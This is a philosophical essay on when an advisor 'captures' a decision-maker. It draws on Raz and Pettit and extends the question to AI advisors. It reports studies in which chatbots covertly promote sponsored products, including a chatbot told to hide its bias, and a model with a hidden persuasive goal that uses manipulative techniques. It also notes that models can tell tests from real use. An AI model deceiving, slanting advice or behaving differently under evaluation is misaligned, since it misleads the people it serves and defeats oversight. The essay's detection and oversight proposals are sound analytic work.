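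Raz was writing about authorities that issue commands, whereas an advisor only makes recommendations. But a minister who follows 38 of 40 recommendations may have adopted a policy of deferring to her advisor, and the thesis can be applied to that policy. The policy easily meets the thesis's standard if she decides far better by following him than she would alone. She already had reasons to keep the cost of debt down, and he helps her act on them.

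The independence condition limits how far she should defer. Some choices, such as whom to marry, are worth making oneself even if someone else would make them better. A minister has fewer such choices in office than in private life, because the public usually cares more about a sound budget than about who worked it out. But voters elected her partly to decide whether pensioners or taxpayers should bear a cost, so she has a second reason, besides Hardwig's, not to defer on that decision.

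Philosophers disagree about whether a person who defers to an authority should replace her own reasons with its judgment or weigh that judgment together with everything else she knows. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) prefers the second approach for highly reliable AI systems, partly because it keeps people engaged and slows the loss of their expertise.

When the minister and her advisor disagree, she should normally follow the better judge, so weighing his advice need not mean compromising. But suppose she knows something unusual about one bank, perhaps that its chairman has lied to her before, and her judgment about that bank is 95 per cent reliable, compared with 90 per cent for the advisor's. If their errors are independent, she is right in 68 per cent of their disagreements about it. A minister who had replaced her judgment with his would get that 68 per cent wrong.

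### Where good results are not enough

An advisor who has been bought can satisfy the normal justification thesis. Suppose that half of all proposed rescues are justified, and that this advisor recommends every justified one and 70% of the others. Suppose also that the minister is right 60% of the time when she decides alone. If she always follows him, she will be right 65% of the time, so by the thesis she does better to follow him.

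A defender of Raz could reply that she should compare the paid advisor with her best alternative. If the ministry's forecasters are right 75 times in 100, she has no good reason to follow a man who is right 65 times. But then he can get rid of the forecasters, which makes him the best source she has, and the thesis favours deferring to him. Her colleagues should instead compare him with an equally competent advisor who had no secret employer.

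A more general problem is that results reflect only the advisor's past performance. Suppose the minister follows an excellent advisor and could no longer tell if he changed. If good results are enough, nothing is wrong with her position until his advice deteriorates, and she will not notice when it does.

Raz's account also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate, a condition Placani discusses in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Placani thinks this condition causes trouble for Raz's theory, but it explains why the minister's deference may be unjustified before anything goes wrong.

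She can detect a large drop in an advisor's accuracy more reliably than a small one. Suppose she learns afterwards whether each recommendation was right, and becomes suspicious if three or more of the last eight were wrong. If the advisor is right 90 per cent of the time, she would wrongly suspect him in only 4 per cent of such reviews. If his accuracy fell to 50 per cent, she would become suspicious 86 per cent of the time, but if it fell to 80 per cent, only 20 per cent of the time. Eight major decisions also take her more than seven months. It may take years to find out whether a bank rescue was right, and she never finds out whether the uncheckable advisor's recommendations were right.

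Some writers also doubt that accuracy can confer authority at all. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that someone who knows more is therefore entitled to rule. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's thesis does not explain what makes a democratic authority legitimate. The minister holds her office because her party won an election, and an advisor who would make better budgets does not thereby acquire that office.

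### Pettit on the kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit judges power by who controls it, whatever its results. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) traces the idea to ancient Rome, where a slave depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master. Even if a kind master let him do almost anything, the slave was unfree, because he could do it only as long as the master was willing.

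Pettit defines *interfering* with a choice as removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or credibly threatening to do so, and *dominating* a choice as having the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Someone can dominate a choice without ever using this power. They must know they have it, but the person they dominate need not know.

This account applies to advisors because they can misrepresent a decision-maker's options. The minister's advisor can't veto a loan, but he may be able to make it look ruinous. If nobody would find out, he has the power to interfere with her choice, even if he is honest. Oberman's measure of what a person can secure against the worst possible advice relies on the same idea.

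Pettit's example of a kind master is Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law and culture of the time give him power over his wife, Nora. His goodwill might answer a complaint that he treats her as an inferior, but it doesn't answer a complaint about domination, because she still depends on that goodwill lasting. The uncheckable advisor puts the minister in a similar position, although the advisor never asked for the power and may not enjoy it.

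Not every possible danger counts as domination. A junior economist might one day win the minister's complete trust and mislead her, but she should worry about this only as far as it is likely. Her present advisor can already mislead her, and for Pettit that power is a separate ground for complaint, even if the advisor will almost certainly never use it.

Two features of the account make it awkward to apply to advisors. First, Pettit holds that domination is clearly objectionable when it threatens a person's *basic liberties*, such as managing her own affairs or changing where she lives. Setting a national budget is not one of the minister's personal liberties. The citizens who live under the budget have a stronger complaint. They can vote her government out, but if she cannot check her advisor, their vote gives them little control over him.

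The other difficulty is that Pettit's account requires the dominator to know of his power. An AI advisor might not know that the minister would believe anything it told her. It would not then dominate her, though a company that could alter it and knew that she relied on it might. Other theorists would not require a dominating agent. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes warehouse workers whose hours an algorithm can cut, and who usually have no way to contest its decisions. Some philosophers would say that a system can dominate such workers, while Pettit and his allies would look for the people who dominate them through it.

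### Does every trusted doctor dominate patients?

If unused power to mislead is enough for domination, then domination seems to be everywhere. A doctor could talk trusting patients into operations they don't need, and a naturally persuasive person could talk gullible people out of their savings. Marilyn Friedman, a critic of Pettit, pointed out that anyone who can help a frail person up the stairs can also throw her down them. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination", because a complaint that applies to nearly all human relationships is hardly worth making.

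Pettit's defenders reply that what matters is what a person can do without being held to account. A doctor is physically able to mislead her patients, but she can't do so at will, because she risks losing her licence if she lies and her patients can get a second opinion or go elsewhere. *Civic Republican Medical Ethics* suggests further checks, including tribunals that review the power to interfere as well as its use. Patients who may have psychotic episodes could also agree in advance, on a "crisis card", when their care team may override them.

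The equivalent checks on the minister's advisor are exit, contestation and accountability. The minister can exit if she could replace him without losing the ability to govern. Contestation requires someone who is allowed to see his papers and able to dispute them. He is accountable if he has to answer for misleading her and will probably lose something by it.

These checks do not have to be perfect. Suppose the advisor would gain 10 by misleading the minister once and lose 100 if he were caught. He has no reason to do it if the chance of detection is above 10 per cent. If the forecasters examine one decision in five, chosen at random, and detect six in ten of the deceptions in those they examine, the chance is 12 per cent. The minister can then follow his advice on almost everything without being at his mercy. If the forecasters leave, the chance falls to zero, even though his advice has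 not changed.

How likely someone is to use a power also matters, though it isn't the only thing that does. Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but only ever attacks the Black children. It would be odd to say the white children are just as badly off. Similarly, the paid advisor could mislead the minister about pensions as easily as about his bank, but she has much more to fear from his advice on the bank, so her colleagues should put their checks there first.

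Simpson (2017) raises a deeper objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. If citizens are strong enough to resist their government, they are also strong enough to dominate any individual citizen. Someone in the ministry could similarly object that the forecasters, who have the power to check the advisor, might use it to control the minister themselves.

Pettit replies that a group can have the power to do one thing together without the power to do anything it likes. Drivers who follow the rules of the road can jointly avoid collisions, but those rules give them no way to jointly attack cyclists. The forecasters should therefore do no more than record their own answers to some decisions, as suggested earlier. If they had a general right to approve the adviser's advice, they might take his place.

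Exit, contestation and accountability all fail with the uncheckable advisor. The minister may be free to dismiss him, but she could not tell whether his successor was any better. Her colleagues can read his papers but can't find the mistakes in them, and he can't be punished for a deception nobody can detect. Rost finds the same pattern in a study of how a vastly more capable AI might hold public authority. The checks work independently when experts know somewhat more than the people they serve, but they begin to fail together when the gap becomes extreme, because they all depend on the same ability to oversee the expert. Rost notes that Raz's test also requires this ability, since people who defer must be able to judge the authority's record.

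### Where Raz and Pettit disagree

| Advisor | Raz: should she defer? | Pettit: does he dominate her choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Open lobbyist | No, and she doesn't | No, since she can check his case |
| Paid advisor | On rescues, if she has nobody better | On rescues, unless others check him |
| Flatterer | On debt, but not on rescues | Increasingly, as she stops checking |
| Emergency expert | Yes, for the night | For the night, less so if an inquiry will follow |
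| Protective advisor | On facts, if his record is good | Yes, and he has used his power |
| Uncheckable advisor | Yes on results, but no if she must be able to know it | Yes |

Raz's thesis and Pettit's account lead to the same conclusion about the open lobbyist. Raz's thesis works best for the flatterer, because it separates the subject on which the minister should follow his advice from the one on which she should not. Pettit's account gives little basis for judging whether his advice is good.

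The case of the emergency expert shows the limits of Pettit's account. The expert has great power over the minister for one night, but she would be foolish to refuse his help because of it. Pettit can say that the power is regrettable and that an inquiry afterwards would reduce it. That seems right, but it does not help her decide what to do that night, whereas Raz's account does.

Raz and Pettit disagree most sharply about the protective advisor. His warning led the minister to the decision she would have made with honest figures, so in one sense he helped her conform to her own reasons. For Pettit, he interfered with her choice by misrepresenting an option. Raz's independence condition brings his view closer to Pettit's, because whether to cut pensions is a choice the minister should make herself.

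*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds for objecting to him: manipulation fails to respect a person's autonomy, and it replaces the choice of someone who probably knows her own situation best with that of an outsider who lacks critical information. The second ground is weaker against an expert advisor, who may know far more about bonds than the minister does. But he was guessing about what she would regret, and she knew more about that than he did.

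When the minister cannot check her advisor, the answer depends on whether Raz's thesis requires that she be able to know it is satisfied. If it does not, she may defer to him completely. If it does, Raz would object that she no longer has grounds for her trust, and Pettit objects that she is at the advisor's mercy. The requirement should stay, because without it a minister would count as well served until her advisor betrayed her, and she could never discover the betrayal.

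### Three verdicts that one word can hide

When colleagues say an advisor has captured the minister, they may mean that he did wrong, that she has lost control, or that her decisions were bad. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) draws a related distinction about how computer systems use power. It argues that people should care about what the powerful decide, how they decide it, and whether they have the authority to do so. Justifying the decision addresses only the first concern.

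| Advisor | Did he do wrong? | Has she lost control? | Were the decisions bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open lobbyist | No | No | No |
| Paid advisor | Yes | Not while others check his advice | No |
| Flatterer | Yes | Partly | On rescues |
| Emergency expert | No | For one night | No |
| Protective advisor | Yes | On that decision | No |
| Uncheckable advisor | No | Yes | No |

The four signs are relevant to different verdicts. A concealed agenda and cultivated dependence are mainly evidence about the advisor's conduct, and divergence is evidence about the decisions. Crowding out is evidence about control, and so is dependence once it is so deep that the minister could not use another source if she had one. The two-sign rule gave such odd results because adding up the signs mixes these separate questions.

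Capture is a lasting loss of control, and that definition requires none of the four signs. A hidden agenda can cause this loss if it goes unnoticed for years, and so can flattery or the departure of the forecasters. Her colleagues have to establish whether she, or someone acting for her, could notice that the advice had stopped serving her purposes and then change course. If so, she has not been captured, even if she defers very heavily to the advice.

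As in Miss Allcard's case, the minister may have lost control even if the adviser acted in good faith, so capture does not need the intent that Carpenter and Moss require. Pettit similarly argues that there can be a legitimate complaint about domination without an offender, and that the complaint should then go to whoever can put things right. He warns that looking for someone to blame can distract people from repairing their institutions.

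Good advice can therefore be capture. The advisor whom the minister cannot check now directs her decisions, even though he does so exactly as she would wish. She still sets the aims, such as holding down the cost of debt without cutting pensions, but whether her decisions serve those aims now depends entirely on him. If he began to serve other aims, she would go on giving the same instructions and signing the papers.

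She is worse off than a minister whose forecasters have drifted away, because nobody she could hire would be able to check her advisor's work. The other minister can hire new forecasters to check her own advisor's work.

The minister loses something even while the results are good. She answers to parliament for her decisions, but she can no longer say from her own knowledge, or from anyone else's, that they serve the public. One could object that "capture" is too harsh a word when she gets 90 decisions in 100 right. The word does carry an accusation, so her colleagues should make clear that they are not accusing the advisor of anything.

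The verdicts also lead to different remedies. The minister's colleagues should dismiss the paid advisor but leave his rescue in place, since it was justified. They should get her to stop following the flatterer on rescues and give her practice in deciding without him. They should thank the emergency expert, hold an inquiry, and make sure that more than one person understands the contracts next time.

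Dismissing the uncheckable advisor would restore the minister's control, but she would make many more mistakes without him. *Civic Republican Medical Ethics* considers a similar choice about carers whose power nobody can fully control, and concludes that avoiding such power is a major advantage but does not justify unlimited harm to human health. Likewise, a captured minister has lost something important, but her colleagues still have to ask how much good advice she should give up to regain control of her decisions.

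## How to judge an AI advisor whose advice is usually good

Suppose the minister's advisor is an AI system that has served her well for three years. When her colleagues worry about its influence, she answers with a short argument:

1. The system's advice is usually good.
2. So it is reasonable for her to follow it.
3. So its influence on her is legitimate.

The same argument would defend many excellent human advisors. But a non-economist will find the first claim hard to prove, and neither conclusion follows from that claim without further premises.

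### How she could know that the advice is good

The minister can't check the advice by redoing the economics. Hardwig described a layperson's trust in an expert as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that a novice can have good evidence about an expert without sharing the expert's reasons. He considers a layperson who must choose between two rival experts, and lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

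- the arguments that each expert gives;
- the agreement of other experts;
- assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an expert. Lange notes that some think an authority must have beliefs. Majszak and Sartori argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026) that an AI can be a source of authority and trust without being an expert. The minister only needs to know whether she can rely on the system, so she can use Goldman's list either way.

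Arguments are the least useful of the five when the advisor is an AI. The minister often can't tell whether either economist's premises are true, but she may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as some evidence of greater expertise. He trusts speed and smoothness much less, because debaters can acquire both without knowing more about the subject. An AI system is quick and smooth on nearly every subject. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) found that people most often preferred financial advice written in an expert's style, even when no label showed its source. Answering every objection is also weaker evidence of expertise than it used to be, since AI systems can now out-argue champion debaters.

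Agreement helps only if the second source would have been less likely to agree had the first been wrong. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand of them add nothing to his word, even if he is very reliable. Suppose the AI system recommends 90 in 100 justified bank rescues and 10 in 100 unjustified ones. Its recommendation then multiplies the odds that a rescue is justified by nine. If a second source agrees, that multiplies the odds again by this ratio:

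P(second agrees, given that the first is right) / P(second agrees, given that the first is wrong)

If a second system agrees with the first 80 per cent of the time whether the first is right or wrong, the ratio of those two rates is one, and its agreement is worthless as evidence even though it sometimes disagrees. If it agrees 90 per cent of the time when the first is right and 45 per cent when the first is wrong, the ratio is two. A minister who began at even odds and was 90 per cent confident after hearing the first system would then become about 95 per cent confident. Because different AI systems tend to make the same mistakes, the ratio for a second system is probably closer to one than a minister would assume from its separate brand name. Goldman adds that the second source need not start from scratch. An economist who reads the system's reasoning and looks hard for objections also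 provides evidence if she would have caught a false conclusion.

An AI's closest equivalent to credentials is its scores on benchmarks and safety evaluations. These scores measure ability better than loyalty. They also apply only to the version tested, so they may be a poor guide after an update.

A novice can often investigate an advisor's interests easily. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. An AI system owns no shares, so the minister has to look at the interests of its developer and its operator, the organisation that sets it up and writes its standing instructions, which she may never see. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole profession is even harder to detect, because the colleagues who might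 have exposed it have it too. The same would be true of AI systems that learned from similar text.

Goldman considers track records potentially the best evidence. Few people today can check a prediction that Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can. The minister can likewise compare forecasts of tax receipts with what the treasury collects. An AI is easy to test this way because her staff can collect hundreds of its forecasts in an afternoon and wait for the results. Questions about past events are less useful because the answers may have been in its training text.

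Bank rescues are much harder to score. Goldman points out that people who know nothing about engines can still judge a repair, because they can see that repaired machines work again and unrepaired ones don't. But the minister never sees what would have happened to the same bank without a rescue.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* objects that novices would need real expertise to use Goldman's criteria as he intended. The objection is strong for a minister working alone, who would have to know, for example, which economists think independently of one another, but weaker for one whose staff can score forecasts and trace funding. With their help, she can establish that the system's advice is good where results arrive quickly, but she has much less evidence about its advice on rare, large decisions.

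### Why average quality is not enough

Two hypothetical advisors each make 1,000 recommendations. The honest one makes ten errors, each doing the public 1 unit of harm. The slanted one gives excellent advice 999 times but distorts one decision, which does 1,000 units of harm.

| | Honest advisor | Slanted advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 recommendations | 10 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.9% |
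| Total loss (units) | 10 | 1,000 |

The slanted advisor is more accurate but does a hundred times as much harm, so a minister who chose between them by accuracy would choose the wrong one. The example is extreme, but the pattern is plausible, because anyone who wanted to exploit her trust would wait for a decision worth distorting, while honest errors are not especially likely to occur where a bank stands to gain most.

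Weighting each error by the harm it caused would be an improvement. But the weighted record would depend on a handful of large decisions, and the minister might wait years to learn how they turned out. The slanted advisor would also have a perfect record by this measure until it made a very harmful error.

The fact that an AI advisor usually gives good advice is a reason to follow it only if its errors are not concentrated where they would do the most damage, or if someone would probably catch them there.

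### What a clean record proves

The minister might reply that she has watched the system closely and never caught it slanting its advice. How much this proves depends on how often a biased system would do so and how easily she would notice.

Let *s* be the chance, before she looks at the record, that the system is slanted. Let *k* be the number of slanted recommendations it would have made by now if it were, and *d* the chance that she spots each one. Assume that she never raises a false alarm. If she has spotted nothing, the chance that the system is slanted is now:

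*s*(1 − *d*)^*k* / (*s*(1 − *d*)^*k* + 1 − *s*)

Suppose *s* is 5 per cent, *d* is 20 per cent, and the system has made 1,000 recommendations. If a slanted system would have slanted ten of them, her clean record reduces the chance of slant from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If it would have slanted only one, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. The total number of recommendations does not appear in the formula, so another 9,000 sound recommendations on tax receipts would give her no further evidence about whether the system would slant a single decision about a bank.

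An experiment on book buying suggests that a 20 per cent chance of spotting slant is not low. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people using a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them.

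Afterwards, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books it favoured. They scored each participant by the share of suspected books that were sponsored, giving zero to anyone who had noticed no bias. The average score was 17.9 per cent, and it fell to 9.5 per cent when the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing. This score is not quite the same as the chance of spotting one slanted recommendation, and a minister choosing a rescue plan may check more carefully than someone choosing a novel. But if her chance of spotting each slanted recommendation were 9.5 per cent, a clean record would leave a 1.9 per cent chance that the advisor was slanted if a slanted advisor would have made ten such recommendations, and a 4.5 per cent chance if it would have made one.

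The formula also assumes that the minister has an independent chance of noticing each slanted recommendation. When the chatbot promoted books without being told to hide it, only 22.3 per cent of participants noticed any bias, but those who did were about 80 per cent accurate in saying which books it favoured. Perhaps some people can see a given kind of slant and others can't. If the minister has a 20 per cent chance of being someone who would see it every time, she learns no more from seeing no slant in ten examples than in one, and the chance of slant stays at about 4 per cent.

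Her success may also make her less watchful. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of people checking facts with an AI's help, those who trusted the AI more tended to use the underlying evidence less, though the correlation was modest (−0.29). If trust works this way in a ministry, the minister is less likely to notice slanted advice in her third year than in her first.

A clean record is therefore good evidence against frequent slant of a kind she could recognise, but weak evidence against rare slant. It still lowers the chance that the system is slanted, so it gives her no reason to accuse the system of anything. The remaining 4 per cent chance of slant matters because of the losses slant could cause. With the losses in the earlier example, she should expect to lose about 50 units over the next 1,000 recommendations, about 40 from possible slant and only 10 from honest mistakes.

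The formula isn't specific to AI. A human economist who had made a thousand good recommendations and secretly held a stake in one bank would have the same clean record. If the minister dismissed her AI system for this reason alone, she would have to dismiss every human advisor too.

### From reasonable to legitimate

The book experiment is also a counterexample to the last step of the minister's argument. Because Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, those books were probably no worse on average than the others. The participants had little reason to distrust the chatbot, and many may have got a book they would enjoy. The researchers let each person keep the book or take a dollar instead, and found no significant difference in this choice between those whom the chatbot had steered and everyone else. After learning which books were sponsored, a net 5 per cent or so of participants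 in the persuasion groups switched from the book to the dollar, but most of those who had kept their book still kept it.

These people were reasonable to follow the recommendation, and it turned out well for many of them. But the chatbot was promoting books for a sponsor they knew nothing about, and knowing this would have given them good reason to discount its advice. A person can reasonably follow advice given what she knows, even when the influence is illegitimate because someone has kept information from her.

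In another version, the researchers warned participants about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books. In that version, 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than the earlier 61.2 per cent. The promotion's influence was about as strong, but the warning and labels gave participants a fair chance to allow for it.

The last step also fails if nobody can check the system. As with the uncheckable advisor, the minister would then be captured no matter how good the advice was.

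### What differs with an AI

An AI's advice can become slanted at several stages without anyone intending it. Developers often train systems with a *preference model*, which predicts the answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes rated answers higher when they had more potential to distort a user's beliefs or values, so training with it could slant a system's advice even if the developer meant well. Slant can also appear after training. In So and Imas's study, models favoured the bonus of the chief executive they reported to, although their instructions told them to be objective.

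An operator can also add slant deliberately and easily. Salvi and colleagues needed only written instructions, and all five models they tested were similarly effective. Some operator slant may be just as easy to remove. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding a request of about thirty tokens, or word fragments, removed the tendency to recommend sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored product was harmful. The minister could ask for a table of every rescue option with its cost and beneficiaries. She should still ask someone else whether the table leaves out an option.

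One AI model may advise many decision-makers. Suppose twenty finance ministries each have a human advisor with a 4 per cent chance of being slanted. If the advisors are unconnected, one or two ministries may well have a slanted advisor, but it is almost impossible that all twenty do. If the ministries instead share one AI system with the same chance of being slanted, and any slant affects them all, there is a 4 per cent chance that all twenty get slanted advice at once.

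The ministries could also pool what they notice. Suppose the chance of slant starts at the original 5 per cent, and a slanted system would have given each ministry one slanted recommendation. If each ministry had an independent 20 per cent chance of spotting its own, and none did, the chance of slant would fall to about 0.06 per cent. One ministry alone could lower it only to 4 per cent. Pooling would not help against an operator who had slanted the system for only one country.

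### Changing one fact at a time

The most useful difference between an AI advisor and a human one is that her colleagues can put the same question to the AI many times. They could give it the same rescue paper four hundred times, with a different bank's name in half the copies, to see whether the name changes its advice. A human advisor would soon realize that this was a test.

So and Imas recommend a simple screen for organisations. They would keep the task fixed, change whether the person the system reports to has an incentive that conflicts with the organisation's interests, and measure how far the recommendation moves. The minister's colleagues could adapt it as follows:

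1. They take a realistic file on a failing bank, with all the figures that the system would normally see.
2. They make two versions that differ only in who gains from a rescue. In one, the main creditor is an investor in the system's developer. In the other, it is an unconnected pension fund of the same size.
3. They run each version many times in fresh sessions and compare how often the system recommends a rescue.
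4. They add a placebo, a pair of files in which the creditor gains nothing from the decision either way. A similar difference there would suggest that the system is reacting to the creditor's name for some other reason.
5. They repeat the test with the reporting line changed, so that the system answers to the minister in one version and to parliament's auditor in the other.

Smaller differences take more runs to detect. If the system recommends a rescue 50 per cent of the time in one version and 60 per cent in the other, testers would need nearly 400 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A gap of 2 points would take nearly 10,000 runs of each. That would be affordable with many AI systems, but a quick test might still miss a slant of that size.

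The test shows only whether the changed fact affects the advice. It does not prove that the system has an intention or that either recommendation is right. It can also be hard to change only one fact. So and Imas note that their own test changed both whom the model answered to and who received its recommendation, so either could have caused the effect.

The testers also have to guess who the system might be favouring. Swapping creditors will not reveal a secret agreement between the developer and an insurance company. The test also cannot detect a bias that both versions share. For example, a system that favours all banks over taxpayers could pass the test by recommending a rescue equally often whoever the creditor is.

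A system can also slant its advice through the questions it asks before making a recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this in simulated shopping. An assistant with a favoured product can ask about a feature in which that product excels and never ask about one the shopper cares about more. The recommendation may then follow from the shopper's honest answers and still be wrong for the shopper. An AI advisor could similarly ask the minister how much she cares about protecting depositors but never ask whether shareholders should bear the first losses. A test that gives the system a complete file would not detect this, so her colleagues would also need to run one in which the system asks its own questions and someone answers from a fixed script.

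AI models can often tell a test from real use (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), so passing a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What evaluations of manipulation measure

Several large evaluations published in 2026 include some of this testing, but they cover the four signs of capture unevenly.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Most participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques with some of these participants and to pursue the goal without deception with others. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

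In the policy conversations, the researchers counted uses of eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. The model used at least one in 30.3 per cent of its responses when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when given only the hidden goal. But using more of these techniques often made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds or acted on the advice, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. An overseer who counted manipulative phrases in the minister's briefings would therefore learn something about the system's conduct, but little about how much it had influenced her.

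The model had the most success with investments and the least with health, and results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a test in one field or country may not apply to another. A finance ministry should therefore not rely much on a test that used advice about food supplements.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 invented scenarios and scored them for 15 strategies, including encouraging dependency. A second AI played the user in each four-turn conversation, and a third AI did most of the scoring. Flattering feedback was among the most common strategies. Encouraging dependency was less common, but conversations with more of it tended to leave the simulated user less able to resist. Real people may react differently. Akbulut and colleagues also found that their model used manipulative techniques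 more often with simulated people than with real ones, so scores from simulated conversations may exaggerate the problem.

| Evaluation | Concealed agenda | Cultivated dependence | Crowding out | Divergence from reflective interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | The researchers supply one and measure its effects | Only related techniques | Only related techniques | Measures changed beliefs and actions, without asking what people would endorse |
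| Yue and colleagues | Scores signs of hidden strategy | Yes, over four turns | No | No |
| Salvi and colleagues | The researchers supply one and measure whether people notice | No | No | Partly, by asking again after revealing the sponsor |
| Sharma and colleagues | No | Signs in single conversations | No | Potential for it in single conversations |

None of these evaluations can show whether a person still has anyone else to ask for advice. They also don't follow one person for years, and a minister might take that long to lose the habit of deciding for herself. A good score is a reason to trust a system's conduct in conversations like those tested, but the minister's colleagues have to investigate her relationship with the system themselves.

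### Questions for the minister and her overseers

The four signs can guide that investigation. The minister can ask herself some of the questions, while others are better asked by an overseer outside her advisory circle who has a duty to check, such as parliament's auditor.

| Sign | The minister asks | The overseer asks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed agenda | Who gains if I follow this, and who wrote the system's instructions? | Does the advice change when only the beneficiary changes? | The full instructions, the operator's contracts, tests that vary one fact |
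| Cultivated dependence | What would I decide before reading the advice? | Does she follow the system most where it is most accurate? Does it praise her for agreeing? | Her provisional decisions, accuracy by subject, paired tests of its replies |
| Crowding out | Who could have told me that this was wrong, and when did I last ask them? | Did that person have the same data, enough time and no sight of the system's answer? | Dated opinions, staffing records, an example of a second opinion that changed a decision |
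| Divergence from reflective interests | Could I defend this in parliament without mentioning the system? | Does the decision fit her mandate and her recorded reasons, and if not, can she explain the change? | Statutes, early statements of her aims, her answers to a related problem the system has never discussed with her |

An overseer should usually check for crowding out first. It is the easiest to establish, because dates and staff lists are hard to dispute. The other questions are also difficult to answer if nobody competent remains to help.

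One bad answer doesn't establish capture. It would be more worrying if the minister had lost the ability she had two years ago to reach a provisional decision, the system had since discouraged her from trying, and she no longer knew whom else to ask.

The overseer also needs to be able to act on the answers. According to Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for raising and fixing problems. An auditor who can read every briefing but can't suspend the system lacks the power to intervene. One who sees only the final recommendation lacks the access needed to understand the situation, and may too readily believe a confident account of the reasoning.

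### A presumption that grows with the stakes

Her colleagues can't ask all these questions about every recommendation. One solution is to presume that the minister should not act on the system's advice alone, and to make this presumption stronger the more important the decision is and the harder it is to check. She could ignore the presumption for a routine forecast. For a bank rescue, someone would have to rebut it, for example with an independent opinion and the results of tests that varied who would benefit. Like a bank's duty to take precautions in *Etridge*, the presumption would apply without any accusation of wrongdoing.

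There is good reason to consider how hard an AI advisor's claims are to check. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that reliance on an AI in high-stakes work is warranted only if users can in practice inspect, interpret and contest the basis of its claims. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) lists falsifiability, alongside competence and virtuous behaviour, as a requirement for a trustworthy system. For example, an advisor who recommends a rescue gives the minister something to check by predicting that deposits will stop falling within two weeks, rather than that the rescue will "support confidence".

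How much she loses from the presumption depends on what it makes her do. Suppose she makes ten large decisions a year, and each ordinary mistake costs 100 units. The system is right 90 per cent of the time, and she is right 60 per cent of the time without it. There is also a 4 per cent chance that the system will distort one decision, which would cost an extra 1,000 units. An independent check costs 2 units and catches six in ten bad recommendations, whatever caused them, in time for her to choose correctly.

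| Policy | Ordinary mistakes | Slant | Checks | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the system | 100 | 40 | 0 | 140 |
| Ignore it and decide alone | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Follow it after a check | 40 | 16 | 20 | 76 |

If she presumed that the system was slanted and therefore ignored it, she would lose far more than she would from the slant itself. If the presumption led her to check the advice instead, she would reduce her losses by almost half, mostly by catching mistakes unrelated to any slant. Her colleagues could therefore defend the checks even to someone certain that the system was not slanted.

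A check is worth making if the chance of a bad recommendation, multiplied by the loss it would cause and by the chance of catching it, exceeds the cost of the check. With the same figures, and counting only ordinary mistakes, a check on a large decision costs 2 units and saves 0.1 × 100 × 0.6, or 6 units, on average. It would not be worth making if a mistake cost less than about 33 units. Checking every forecast would waste money and delay good advice, and the minister might start approving the checks without reading them.

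This rule is harder to apply when advice is hard to check. If a decision is so technical that a check catches only one bad recommendation in ten, the check saves 1 unit and uses 2. The presumption should be strongest in such cases, but the usual way of rebutting it no longer works. The minister could instead choose a plan others can understand, or take a step she can reverse. For example, she could guarantee a bank's deposits for three months before committing to ten years. If the bank will fail by morning and there is no smaller step, she should follow the best advice she has and arrange the check afterwards.

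An AI advisor should not automatically face more suspicion than a human one. A shared AI system can mislead many governments at once, and its operator can slant its advice by adding a few sentences to its instructions, so some extra caution is justified. But an official's colleagues can read those instructions, if the operator allows it, and can ask the system the same question hundreds of times. An AI that has passed such tests may deserve less suspicion than an economist with undisclosed investments. If the operator refuses to show the instructions or allow the tests, the ministry should not use the system for its largest decisions, even if its advice on smaller ones has been good.
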